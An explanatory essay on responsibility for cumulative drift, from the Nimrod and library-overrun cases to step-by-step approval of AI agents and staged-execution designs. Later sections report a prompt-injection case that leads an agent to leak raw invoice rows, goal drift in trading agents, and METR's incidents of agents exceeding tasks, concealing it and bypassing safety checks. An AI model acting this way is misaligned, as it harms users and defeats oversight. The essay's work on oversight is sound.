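Those people often know things that are not in any document. No one at the Nimrod's home base had helped write its safety case, and very few people there knew it existed. In the offshore pilot, one platform worker joined for the afternoon and, according to Goff and Holroyd, contributed a great deal that only direct experience could provide.

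But operators may also have stopped noticing what is wrong, like the people who walked past the corroded refuge. Goff and colleagues therefore want periodic reviews by outsiders who do not know the site or its habits. Haddon-Cave, however, wanted the armed forces to write their own safety cases instead of hiring consultants. The two recommendations are compatible if operators help write the review and outsiders challenge it. The outsiders should form their own view of the site before they read the last report.

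Outside reviewers help only if they examine what they approve. QinetiQ was officially independent, but it approved reports it had not read. Haddon-Cave also proposed renaming the "safety case" the "risk case", so that its writers would look for ways an aircraft could fail instead of collecting evidence that it was safe. The new name would not make anyone read the reports, but it would prompt reviewers to start with a more useful question, which is how the aircraft could fail.

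## Who is responsible for an outcome no one approved

After a bad outcome, everyone who signed an approval can offer the same defence:

1. Each approver is responsible only for what they approved.
2. Nobody approved the total.
3. Therefore nobody is responsible for the total.

By definition, nobody approves the total in cumulative drift. This is a weaker defence than it sounds, because people can be responsible for things they merely allowed, as a night watchman can be for a burglary if he leaves the gate unlocked. The library's manager never received a proposal for a 26.5 million dollar building, but by the twentieth request could see that the cost had reached about 25.3 million, and agreed to add another 1.26 million. The council had approved a rule that limited each rise but not the total.

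### Acts that do harm together

The claim that people answer only for their own step is also doubtful. In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) argued that an act that harms nobody by itself can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. He listed five mistakes in "moral mathematics", one of which is to assume that if an act is wrong because of its effects, only the effects of that particular act matter. Suppose two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot would have killed him. Neither made any difference, given what the other did, so this assumption implies that neither acted wrongly, which Parfit thought absurd.

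Parfit's best-known example has a thousand torturers and a thousand victims. Each torturer used to turn one victim's dial a thousand times. Now each presses a button that turns every victim's dial by one notch. The victims suffer as much as before, although no single torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit thought each torturer was acting just as wrongly as before.

This argument is more useful in the pressure tank case, where each reviewer's approval raised the risk of a rupture from 1 percent to 100 percent only because the other reviewer also approved. It is unnecessary in the library case, because every rise cost at least 500,000 dollars and the manager is responsible for each one in the ordinary way.

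Giving each reviewer half the responsibility would be a mistake. Parfit imagined four people whose combined weight on a platform could lift 100 trapped miners to safety. If any of the four left, all the miners would die. Someone who counted their share as 25 lives might leave to save 50 people elsewhere, and 50 more people would die than if they had stayed.

#### Approvers who don't know about the other steps

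One objection is that an approver may not know about the other approvals. Parfit's principle about joint harm applies only to people who know the relevant facts and believe that enough others will act in the same way. The torturers know what the others are doing, but the reviewer who approved removing the valve had no reason to expect a request to remove the alarm.

Parfit later withdrew the appeal to joint effects altogether. In the unfinished draft *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) argued that the effects of single acts are enough to explain these cases. Each torturer inflicts a great deal of pain, spread thinly over a thousand people. He also wrote that blame applies only to individuals, and that whether someone acted wrongly in the ordinary sense depends on what they had reason to believe.

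Other philosophers still defend the earlier view. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, a 2004 article, argues that an act can be wrong as part of a harmful set even if mere participation has no moral weight. One critic had thought Parfit would have to give participation such weight.

The choice between these views makes little difference to approvers, because under both, a person's blame depends on what they knew or should have known about the other steps. The person who approves the first 5 percent rise has no earlier rises to notice, but someone who approves the fifteenth, which takes the cost past double the original, should have known about the others if those requests are in the file.

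It also shouldn't matter whether other people caused the earlier damage. Parfit imagined a torturer's nephew who is offered the chance to press the button once on a day when lightning, rather than the other torturers, has already half-primed the machines. Parfit thought pressing it would be just as wrong, since the victims would feel the same. Likewise, an engineer who approves a change to a pressure vessel should allow for existing corrosion as carefully as for changes that colleagues have approved.

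### Many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the difficulty of finding who is responsible within a large organization "the problem of many hands". So many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to hold any of them responsible. Thompson thought two common responses, blaming whoever is in charge and blaming the whole organization, both distorted the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask whether each person's conduct helped cause the outcome, and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

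*Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) examines the excuses officials give. One is "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." This is often true in organizations, where people are easy to replace. But if it excuses one official, it also excuses everyone who could have taken that official's place, and then nobody is responsible. So the library's manager can't escape responsibility by pointing out that any other manager would have signed.

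Officials also say they had no choice, which usually means they disliked all the options. The manager could have warned the council about the running total even if the rule required approval of each request.

Ignorance is an excuse only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent. According to Thompson, executives are responsible for a subordinate's mistake if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely, even if they didn't foresee the exact one. By this standard, the councillors share responsibility for the overrun, because they allowed an unlimited number of 5 percent rises and should have expected that there might be many.

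Thompson acknowledges a limit to this approach. Even after investigators have blamed everyone who deserves it, the individual faults may seem much too small for the disaster. *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva, 2024) notes that philosophers have discussed the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill and the Mount Erebus plane crash as examples. People were responsible for both, but on leading theories their combined responsibility doesn't cover all the harm.

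This is the strongest point for the "nobody is responsible" argument, but it assumes that blame should match the size of the damage. Parfit's draft rejects that assumption because the amount of damage often depends on luck. On that view, modest blame for an enormous loss doesn't show that someone has escaped responsibility.

### Holding the group responsible

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that an organized group can itself be responsible for what it does. Pettit's argument starts from a kind of vote in which a group reaches a decision that none of its members support. Suppose three councillors must decide whether to add a rooftop reading room to the library. They agree that they should build it only if it is needed, safe and affordable, and they vote on each condition separately.

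| | Needed? | Safe? | Affordable? | Thinks the council should build it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Councillor 1** | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| **Councillor 2** | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| **Councillor 3** | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

All three questions pass two to one, so the council builds a room that every councillor opposes. Pettit thinks it would be unfair to hold any of them responsible for the decision. But List and Pettit consider a group responsible if it faces a choice that matters, can weigh the evidence and controls what it does, and the council itself met all three conditions. Refusing to blame groups would also give them a reason to arrange their decisions so that no individual could be blamed.

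Thompson accepts that governments may fine or condemn organizations but objects to holding only organizations responsible. A fine affects individual members, who may include people who opposed the decision, and individuals have to carry out any reforms.

List and Pettit's argument also requires a group that can make decisions, so it doesn't cover the travellers who stopped using the Ithaca railway.

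### When nobody is responsible

Braham and van Hees, in *Voids or Fragmentation*, define a responsibility void as a situation in which several people's actions lead to an outcome for which none of them is responsible. In their model, a person is responsible for an outcome if they meet three conditions:

- They can plan, act intentionally and tell right from wrong.
- Their action helped cause the outcome, meaning that it was a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that was sufficient to produce it.
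- They had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to contribute to the outcome.

A void arises if nobody meets all three conditions. In an earlier draft, *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (2009), Braham and van Hees called Thompson's and Pettit's conclusions about such cases "too quick". They don't find a void in votes like the one on the reading room. Councillor 1's two yes votes were each needed for a majority, and voting no on every question would have made the room less likely. The same is true of the other two councillors, so all three are responsible.

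Pettit's side can reply that Councillor 1 sincerely believed the room was needed and safe, and could have voted no only by lying. If members have a duty to answer honestly, lying is not a reasonable alternative and the void remains. Duijf and Van De Putte explain that the case against a void here depends on whether untruthful voting is an option. Braham and van Hees think untruthful voting is often permissible.

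Real councillors can usually ask for a final vote on the whole proposal, which is better than lying. If the procedure doesn't allow one, whoever designed it bears some of the responsibility.

A void can also arise, whether or not lying is acceptable, when people have good reason to hold a false belief that makes the harm seem impossible. If the pressure tank's second reviewer had good reason to trust a drawing that still showed the valve, the reviewer would not be responsible for the rupture. But if everyone at the company knew the drawings were months out of date, trusting them would be careless.

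A responsibility void can also arise when people can't coordinate. Two friends agree to meet but forget to say where, and go to different places. Neither had a safer choice. Two engineering teams that must choose matching parts without talking to each other would be in the same position, although somebody might be responsible for preventing them from talking. Braham and van Hees once argued that voids based on false beliefs are too unusual to worry about, but they no longer find that argument convincing outside committees.

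They also prove that if no single person can force whatever outcome they want, no procedure can guarantee both that there are no voids and that everyone responsible is responsible for the same features of the outcome. They prefer to avoid voids and accept that responsibility may be fragmented. For a library with several managers, this could mean that one is responsible for the extra cost of the children's room and another for the delay.

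### How inquiries have allocated blame

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board looked beyond the managers who handled the foam and traced the accident partly to decisions by the White House, Congress and NASA's headquarters, which had strained the shuttle programme's budget and schedule for years. It did not set out to assign personal blame. The board warned that if investigators stop at a technical fault and the person nearest to it, organizations tend to fix the part, replace the person and change little else.

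Haddon-Cave's review of the Nimrod accident criticized three organizations and ten named individuals: five from the Ministry of Defence, three from BAE Systems and two from QinetiQ. Eight of the ten had worked on the safety case or managed that work. He named nobody for the original decision about the hot duct. It was easier to identify the people who had a recent, written duty to examine the whole aircraft than those who had made it dangerous step by step.

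An inquiry can also be so reluctant to blame individuals that its findings are hard to use. Thompson criticizes the 9/11 Commission for this. It cited a "failure of imagination" and reported that information "was not shared", often without saying who should have shared it. One of its chairs later said that naming culprits would have broken up the commission. Thompson argues that reformers need to know who made which decisions, even if they don't want to punish anyone, because otherwise they can't tell whether a job was badly designed or badly done.

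The Columbia and Nimrod inquiries both partly avoided this problem by describing particular decisions in detail. The Columbia board's approach is better for finding pressures that would affect anyone in the same job. The Nimrod review's approach makes it harder for future officials to sign reports they haven't read, but it can suggest that the last people to check were mainly at fault.

### Collective knowledge in American law

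Courts face a similar problem when each employee of a company knows only part of what happened. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than 10,000 dollars in cash by handing a teller several cheques at once, each for less than that amount. Banks had to report cash withdrawals above 10,000 dollars, but the Bank of New England didn't report these, and a jury convicted it on 31 counts.

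The trial judge had told the jury to treat the bank's knowledge as the sum of what its employees knew. If one employee knew one part of the reporting rules and two others knew the rest, the bank knew all of them. The appeals court agreed, reasoning that companies divide up knowledge and should not be able to avoid liability by doing so.

This collective knowledge doctrine would count against the pressure tank's owner. One employee knew that the valve was gone and another knew that the alarm was going, so the law would treat the company as knowing both. But combining what employees knew doesn't prove that the company intended to break the law. The prosecution also had to show that the Bank of New England acted wilfully, and the appeals court cited evidence that the bank had been flagrantly indifferent to its duty to report. In 2010 another federal appeals court refused to combine the innocent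 knowledge of several employees to prove that a contractor had knowingly submitted false claims. The doctrine also applies only to the company, so it doesn't determine which employee, if any, should have put the facts together.

### One person to watch the total

The practical answer is to decide in advance who has to put the facts together. Thompson recommends appointing people to monitor how an organization works and to change it, or recommend changes, when necessary. If they fail to do this, everyone will know whom to hold responsible, even if many people contributed to the harm. He thinks this requires creating new offices rather than adding a duty to existing jobs.

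The overseers need to be both independent and well informed, which can be hard to combine because the people who know an organization best often have friends or career prospects there. Their job also shouldn't give them conflicting goals. Before the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 workers, the same US agency was responsible for promoting offshore drilling and making it safe. The government later split the agency into three. The library's manager has a milder conflict, because the person who wants the building finished also decides whether each rise is acceptable. It would be better for the council's finance officer to watch the total.

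#### Real responsibility or a scapegoat?

Assigning someone this duty can simply give an organization a person to blame. The September 11 commission proposed a National Intelligence Director who would be personally responsible for coordinating American intelligence. According to Thompson, the director never received the authority over budgets and staff that the job required.

Braham and van Hees's third condition helps separate responsibility from scapegoating. In their example, a bank teller who could have stopped a robbery only by risking their life is not responsible for it. Similarly, a finance officer who sees the library's cost rising but has no power to delay a request is not responsible for the next approval, even if their job description says they are. The officer is responsible only for what they could have done, such as warning the council.

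The duty is real if the officer sees every request before the manager signs it, has time to add up the costs and can hold a request until the council votes. Even then, an officer who misses when the total passes its limit is responsible for that failure, not for the whole 16.5 million dollar overrun. The manager and the contractor are still responsible for their own decisions.

Other approvers may pay less attention to the total once somebody else is responsible for watching it, much as QinetiQ's approval reassured people about the Nimrod. Appointing someone to oversee the overseer doesn't solve this, because that person would need an overseer too. Thompson would usually prefer a second body at the same level with a different task, and rules for which one prevails if they disagree. A small project could instead require the finance officer to send the council the original budget and the current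 total every month, since councillors would notice if the report stopped arriving.

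## How step-by-step approval of AI agents fails

A person who supervises an AI agent often has to approve each step and also keep track of the steps' combined effect. The agent works by itself until it reaches an action that needs permission, such as running a command, changing a file or sending an email. It then stops and shows a prompt describing the action, which the person allows or refuses.

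An approval prompt may not show what even a single action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that poor user review contributed to 105. In 31 reports, users approved a prompt that showed a command but not its effect on their files. For example, a request to run setup.py looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains. In 80 reports, including some of those 31, users had let the agent act without asking.

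Clearer prompts would help with such commands, but not when an action is harmful only because of what the agent did several steps earlier.

### The auditor's file

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". One supplier's note contains hidden instructions, known as a prompt injection attack, that lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file named report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has allowed it to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary, so the request passes when judged on its own. But sending the file breaks the user's instruction because it contains raw invoice rows.

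This case is more like the pressure tank than the library, because no running total is growing. The request is dangerous only in combination with an earlier step, and a user who knew about the copied rows would refuse it.

Hossain and colleagues tested whether a different approval prompt would help. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four interfaces. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, for 960 decisions in all. Some unsafe requests were recognizable on their own, while others were recognizable only in light of earlier steps.

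| What volunteers saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A short description of the action** | 55.0 percent | 91.7 percent | 16.3 seconds |
| **The exact details of the action as well** | 43.3 percent | 90.0 percent | 23.4 seconds |
| **Those details, the user's original instruction and a full log in time order** | 32.5 percent | 87.5 percent | 38.6 seconds |
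| **The same facts, with the combined consequence stated** | 24.2 percent | 85.8 percent | 33.2 seconds |

In the invoice case, the last interface showed just above the buttons that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The volunteer had to decide whether the user had allowed that.

Most of the improvement came from showing volunteers the full log instead of the plain prompt, which lowered unsafe approvals by 22.5 percentage points. Unsafe approvals fell by another 8.3 points when the interface also stated the consequence, but this second drop is uncertain. After adjusting for differences between volunteers and tasks, Hossain and colleagues estimated it at 7.9 points, with a 95 percent interval from a drop of 19.7 to a rise of 3.8. For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either interface.

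The drop in legitimate approvals would matter more in ordinary use, where unsafe requests are probably much rarer. Suppose 10 requests in 1,000 are unsafe and people behave as they did in the study. Replacing the plain prompt with the consequence statement would prevent about 3 unsafe approvals and cause about 58 more refusals of legitimate requests. This could be worthwhile if a single leak were very expensive. But people who rarely see an unsafe request may stop looking for one, so the study may overstate how many they would catch. The volunteers were also not professional reviewers, and the analysis was exploratory.

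The consequence statement depends on software that traces where a file's contents came from. In a separate test, this software detected 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps. When Hossain and colleagues removed its record of what had accumulated over those steps, it detected only 16. This drop is clearer evidence that the necessary facts are in the history than the volunteers' decisions are.

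Automatic rules also miss gradual drift if they check one step at a time. *From Admission to Invariants* (2026) simulated agents whose tools, context or delegated tasks gradually changed. The rules found no violation in 3,000 steps, although the agents kept moving further from their starting point. The simulation had drift built in, so it doesn't measure how often real agents drift unnoticed.

### How approval changes with experience

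People hand over more control as they get used to an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed the use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and those with 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its turns, compared with 5 percent for new users.

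Anthropic interpreted this as a change of strategy, with beginners checking each action in advance and experienced users letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. Claude Code required approval by default at the time, so some people may just have been changing the settings to suit their preferences. People who disliked the agent may also have stopped using it before their 750th session, which would make the remaining users look more trusting.

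Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users who keep the permission prompts approved 97 percent of individual requests but rejected 39 percent of the agent's plans. A perfect reviewer would also approve 97 percent of requests if 97 percent were safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. People may also reject a plan because they want a different approach, not because they think it is dangerous.

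A better test is whether people notice a request they should refuse. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent refused it. The share was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most users. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that work without interruption. Even so, such a low refusal rate is a good reason to doubt that prompts provide much protection.

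Developers who carefully review an agent's code do not necessarily review its actions as closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 people who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the other respondents. The difference was not statistically significant. Reading the finished code may not reveal that an agent opened a file of passwords while writing it.

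Knowing about the dangers did not seem to make developers more careful. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more requests.

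### Habit or earned trust?

People may check less because they have seen many similar prompts (habituation), or because they trust an agent that has produced good results.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) found signs of both in 18 interviews and a survey. About a third of the 107 people who answered questions on permissions said they had become less careful over time. A similar share watched the agent less closely after it had performed reliably. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests. Others approved requests because they were in a hurry. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn against software that treats repeated approval as a sign of what a user will want in future.

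The decline among Anthropic's testers looks more like habituation. Fifty safe prompts are some evidence that the next one is safe, but by the estimate used earlier for a contractor's requests, the chance that it is unsafe would still be about 2 percent. That risk is high enough to justify spending a few seconds reading a command that could do serious damage.

More frequent interruptions suggest that experienced users are still paying attention, but mostly to the quality of the work. In Anthropic's usage data, users most often interrupted to add missing technical information or corrections (32 percent) or to stop an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 percent). In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65 percent of developers said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task, and only 34 percent because it was about to run a risky command. Someone who attentively checks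 the quality of the work can still miss a file that should never leave the company.

Fatigue does not fully explain unsafe approvals. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds each supervise 18 simulated actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group first set rules to allow, forbid or ask about four kinds of action. They saw about 11 prompts on average, but blocked fewer of the excessive actions than people who were asked about all 18 actions. In the group with rules, 148 excessive actions went ahead, 133 of them after a participant approved them. Some participants may have thought the extra actions were helpful, or not noticed that they were outside the request.

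### Whether agents keep to their goals

Step-by-step approval is riskier if the agent's aim shifts during a task. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, called this goal drift and measured it in a stock-trading simulation. In one test, they told an agent to maximize profits, then showed it news and emails that favoured cutting carbon emissions. All four models drifted to some degree, although the best kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. More forceful instructions at the start reduced the drift significantly.

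Later models did much better in the same simulation. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found almost no drift over 30 steps in any model except GPT-4o-mini, the one older model they included. But when the newer models took over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted, many of them adopted the drift in its history, and only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted it.

In one version, the newer models had to return to maximizing profits after a temporary period of cutting emissions. Most recognized the right goal and invested new money to suit it, but kept the unsuitable stocks they had inherited. Each purchase would have passed a review of that step alone, even though the portfolio as a whole was wrong. These models are at least a year old, so current ones may behave differently.

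Long tasks don't always cause a steady decline. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) found that coding agents broke their instructions more often under pressure that appealed to a value such as security. The number of steps also mattered, but less consistently. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes tests in which agents ran a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made money in most runs, but every model suddenly broke down in some runs and rarely recovered. A reviewer is more likely to notice a sudden breakdown than a slow change.

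An earlier safety instruction can also stop affecting what an agent does, even though the agent still completes its task. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) tests for this failure separately from ordinary forgetfulness. According to *The Horizon Gap*, one cause may be software that shortens an agent's history by keeping only what seems relevant to the task. If an instruction never to share customer records has not come up for hours, it may look irrelevant until the agent is about to break it. A reviewer who checks only whether the work is progressing would not notice the problem.

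### METR's catalogue of incidents

*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection by METR, which evaluates AI systems, lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against a user's intention. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the collection began as part of a review of risks from agents used inside AI companies, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in that review.

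The cases come from three sources:

- METR took 18 from its own tests of models' abilities. It had found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating and chose the most interesting after a quick review.
- It took 24 from public documents, 21 of them from Anthropic's reports on three models and 3 from an OpenAI blog post.
- Companies in the review supplied the other 2 anonymously.

METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour and used an AI model to grade how far each agent knowingly exceeded its task and how much it tried to hide this. Agents did both in 25 cases, and in 5 they took steps that might have fooled a user who looked more closely. Anthropic's internal incident log also includes cases of agents bypassing safety checks.

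Nobody can calculate a rate of misbehaviour from the 44 cases, because METR did not choose them at random or count how many tasks went well. Many of the cases come from Anthropic, but this does not mean that its agents behave worse than others, since it may have published more detail. METR acknowledges that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe incidents.

The catalogue is also weak evidence about cumulative drift, because METR looked for steps that clearly violated the user's intention. A series of actions that the user approved one by one would usually not qualify. But the cases suggest that records are useful. None of the agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence, so METR thinks routine monitoring could have caught every case. Only 20 percent of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues said they logged or audited what their agents did.

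### Is the AI industry normalizing deviance?

In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger argued in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, an essay on Embrace The Red, that the AI industry risks repeating the cultural failures behind the Challenger accident. He describes language models as unreliable and untrusted parts of a system, but companies let their output trigger important actions and become less careful because this usually goes well. Willison (2025), in a post with the same title, quotes his conclusion that organizations "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

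NASA made a similar mistake with its O-rings. But Vaughan's term, "normalization of deviance", also requires an organization to depart from its own standard, as NASA did when it accepted erosion. Rehberger's standard is a general principle of security engineering, that systems should not trust unreliable output. A company that never adopted this principle for its agents may be reckless, but it has not departed from its own standard.

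Claude Code is a better test because it did have a standard. Users approved commands and file changes unless they chose otherwise. Many stopped reviewing them carefully, but they were separate customers, not one organization. Anthropic officially changed the standard in August 2026, when it announced that automated checks would replace manual approval as the default on its individual and team plans. It published its reasons and test results. The checks blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands in the study with paid testers, who had refused only 13.6 percent. Anthropic still advised people to review high-stakes changes themselves. Because it made the decision openly and based it on new evidence, the change is closer to rebaselining than to normalization of deviance.

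Rehberger's concern does apply to part of that decision. Anthropic compared the checks with people who click through prompts, a habit that the sheer number of prompts may have caused. A comparison with careful review would have been less favourable. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that the checks missed 17 percent of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorized. It concedes that the change is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the software identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented, sometimes because the user had approved a similar action earlier.

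But few people may ever have met the older standard. About 83 percent of the testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session, after few prompts.

Normalization of deviance in Vaughan's sense is more likely inside companies that use agents. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 63 percent of developers said they required approval or warnings before risky actions, and 64 percent said they often approved some type of action without close review, so at least a quarter did both. If their managers know this and treat each month without an incident as evidence that the habit is safe, they are repeating NASA's mistake. Wu and colleagues did not ask what managers knew or had accepted.

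## Designing staged AI execution to limit cumulative drift

Developers can also limit drift by dividing an agent's work differently, instead of asking people to read every prompt more carefully. Eric Drexler and David Dalrymple each proposed using separate systems to write a plan, judge it and carry it out. Their designs address parts of the cumulative drift problem, though it was not their main concern.

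### What the open agency proposals cover

Drexler called his version of staged execution an open agency. Generative models propose several plans for a goal, separate critics help people choose one, and other agents carry it out in small actions with a schedule and a budget. Independent monitors guide revisions to the plan. Drexler thought this suited work such as building a factory or developing a drug, which takes a long time and several kinds of skill.

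He did not discuss how the small actions add up. His limits on time and money apply to each task, and he did not say what happens to them when somebody revises the plan. If every revision reset the limits, they would restrain little, though this is an inference from his design.

Dalrymple's *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, published in 2022 under the name davidad, is a more mathematical version. It separates world modelling, planning and acting. People with a stake in the outcome receive reports on the proposed policy and on what the world would be like without it, then decide together whether to deploy it. The policy runs for a limited time, possibly decades. Because people judge the policy as a whole, its small steps can't add up to something that nobody considered.

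He did not discuss what would happen when the time ran out. A second policy would also be compared with the world without it, but that world would already include everything the first policy had changed.

Dalrymple later replaced this draft with a research programme at ARIA, a British government funding agency. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, described a "gatekeeper" that lets an AI system run only if there is a mathematical proof that it is unlikely to do harm. One example of such a limit is:

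Pr(the AI system harms someone who would have been safe if it had done nothing) < 1 in 10,000

The limit covers the whole course of events, which matters because a hundred stages, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing harm, could have a combined chance of almost 1 percent.

The proof relies on a definition of harm and a mathematical model of the world. Dalrymple expected people and AI systems to improve both through a series of edits, with people reviewing each edit. Drift could return through these edits, although he did not raise the possibility. If reviewers approved a hundred small exceptions to the definition of harm, the proof could be flawless and still give no protection against the harms they had excluded. Somebody would have to compare the current definition with the first one to notice the change.

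A footnote in the same document describes a step test that does carry over. Before each action, a checker must confirm that a simple backup controller could still bring the system to a safe state after it. If the checker can't confirm this in time, the backup takes over, which should work because the checker confirmed one step earlier that it could. The system therefore stays recoverable after any number of steps, as long as nobody redefines the safe states. But the checker only has to find recovery "very likely", so small chances of failure still add up. An agent can also drift far from its plan while remaining recoverable.

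ARIA's programme has since moved 18 million pounds from adapting AI models to building tools for modelling and proof, which it is applying first to cybersecurity. In the 2026 edition of *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann judged timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. He also cited an American defence project in which mathematically verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. This is good evidence for proofs about software, but a proof about what an agent will do to a company or a power grid also needs an accurate model of that company or grid.

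### How earlier departures become premises

In staged execution, an agent often stops at a checkpoint, looks at what exists and writes a new plan for the remaining work. Suppose an agent is moving a company's customer records to a new database, and the approved plan requires complete addresses. At the third stage, the agent discovers that the new address field holds only 40 characters, so it cuts off the rest of any longer address. At the seventh stage, it writes a revised plan in which addresses have up to 40 characters and the delivery labels are designed to fit.

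A reviewer who checks that plan against the database will find it accurate. The rest of the work now depends on the agent's departure from the first plan, so reversing that departure would mean redesigning the labels too.

Prohibitions and budgets can disappear in the same way. A shortened history may leave out a rule, and a revised plan may restart the count of changes. Even a careful reviewer can miss this, because a plan for the remaining work has to start from the current state.

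### Rules for the whole task

The set of rules below is an inference from Drexler's and Dalrymple's designs and from what has worked or failed elsewhere. Neither of them proposed it. The evidence for individual rules comes from separate studies, so it can't show how well the rules work together.

The agent should be able to read the first approved plan and its prohibitions, but not edit them. Software should put the prohibitions into the agent's instructions word for word at every stage, instead of relying on a summary. In the stock-trading simulation, more forceful instructions at the start reduced goal drift. This is encouraging, but it does not test whether repeating instructions helps.

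At each checkpoint, the reviewer should see how far the work has moved from the approved plan and what the next stage would change. A summary such as "4,000 customers now have incomplete addresses" is more useful than a list of 4,000 edits. The approval study with 80 volunteers supports showing the full history of changes, but its evidence for stating their combined effect is less clear.

A revised plan should inherit only the unspent part of the budget, however good the plan is. No experiment is needed to justify this rule, but choosing the size of the budget takes judgement.

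When the next stage would exceed the limit, work should stop until someone with authority over the whole project has reconsidered the whole plan. That person can order repairs, accept the departures as part of a new baseline or cancel the remaining stages, but should not be able to approve just the next stage.

That review should include someone who approved none of the earlier stages. Experiments on replacing decision-makers have had mixed results, so this rule is weaker protection than the limit.

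The system should also save a copy of everything a stage could change before that stage begins, so that it has a state to return to. Somebody should occasionally check that restoring the copy works. Ammann wants verification tools to keep a record of every branch and dead end, which would also help a reviewer find the stage where a departure began. Restoring a copy can't unsend an email or make a leaked file secret again, so the agent should ask before any action that can't be undone, even if it has used none of its budget.

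### Moving customer records in 12 stages

Suppose the company has 100,000 customer records and the agent moves them in 12 stages, such as removing duplicates, converting dates and loading the new tables. The plan lists the changes the new format requires, but each stage also alters 2,000 records, or 2 percent, in ways the plan does not mention. Assume for now that no two stages alter the same record.

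| Stage | Total altered outside the plan by the end of the stage | Limit of 3 percent per stage | Limit of 10 percent in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 2 percent | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
| **5** | 10 percent | Goes ahead | Goes ahead and uses up the limit |
| **6** | 12 percent | Goes ahead | Stops before it starts |
| **12** | 24 percent | Goes ahead | Never reached |

To stop before the sixth stage, the system has to check that stage's effects in advance. It can run each stage on a copy of the database first and compare the result with the original records, ignoring changes that the plan allows. A system that counted only finished changes would stop one stage later, after 12 percent of the records had been altered.

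The agent would normally stop at the same point if its changes overlapped by chance. If each stage altered a random 2 percent of records, about 9.6 percent would differ from the originals after five stages and 11.4 percent after six. But if every stage altered the same 2,000 records, the share that differs from the originals would stay at 2 percent, even if those records got worse each time. A running sum of the alterations would reveal the repeated changes, so both figures are worth keeping.

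Neither figure measures harm that leaves the records unaltered. For example, at the fourth stage the agent might copy all 100,000 records to a folder that every employee can open. This would use none of the budget, and restoring the database would not help anyone whose details a colleague had already read.

A serious change can also affect only a small percentage of records. If the agent removed the "do not contact" mark from 300 records, it would use only 0.3 percentage points, even though some of those customers might be hiding from a violent former partner. The plan therefore also needs to ban some actions outright, such as making copies outside the two databases and changing contact permissions.

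### What companies compare new AI models with

A company that releases many slightly more capable AI models could drift in the same way if it compared each one only with the one before it. AI companies can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code covers the most advanced models, and its drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet its obligations.

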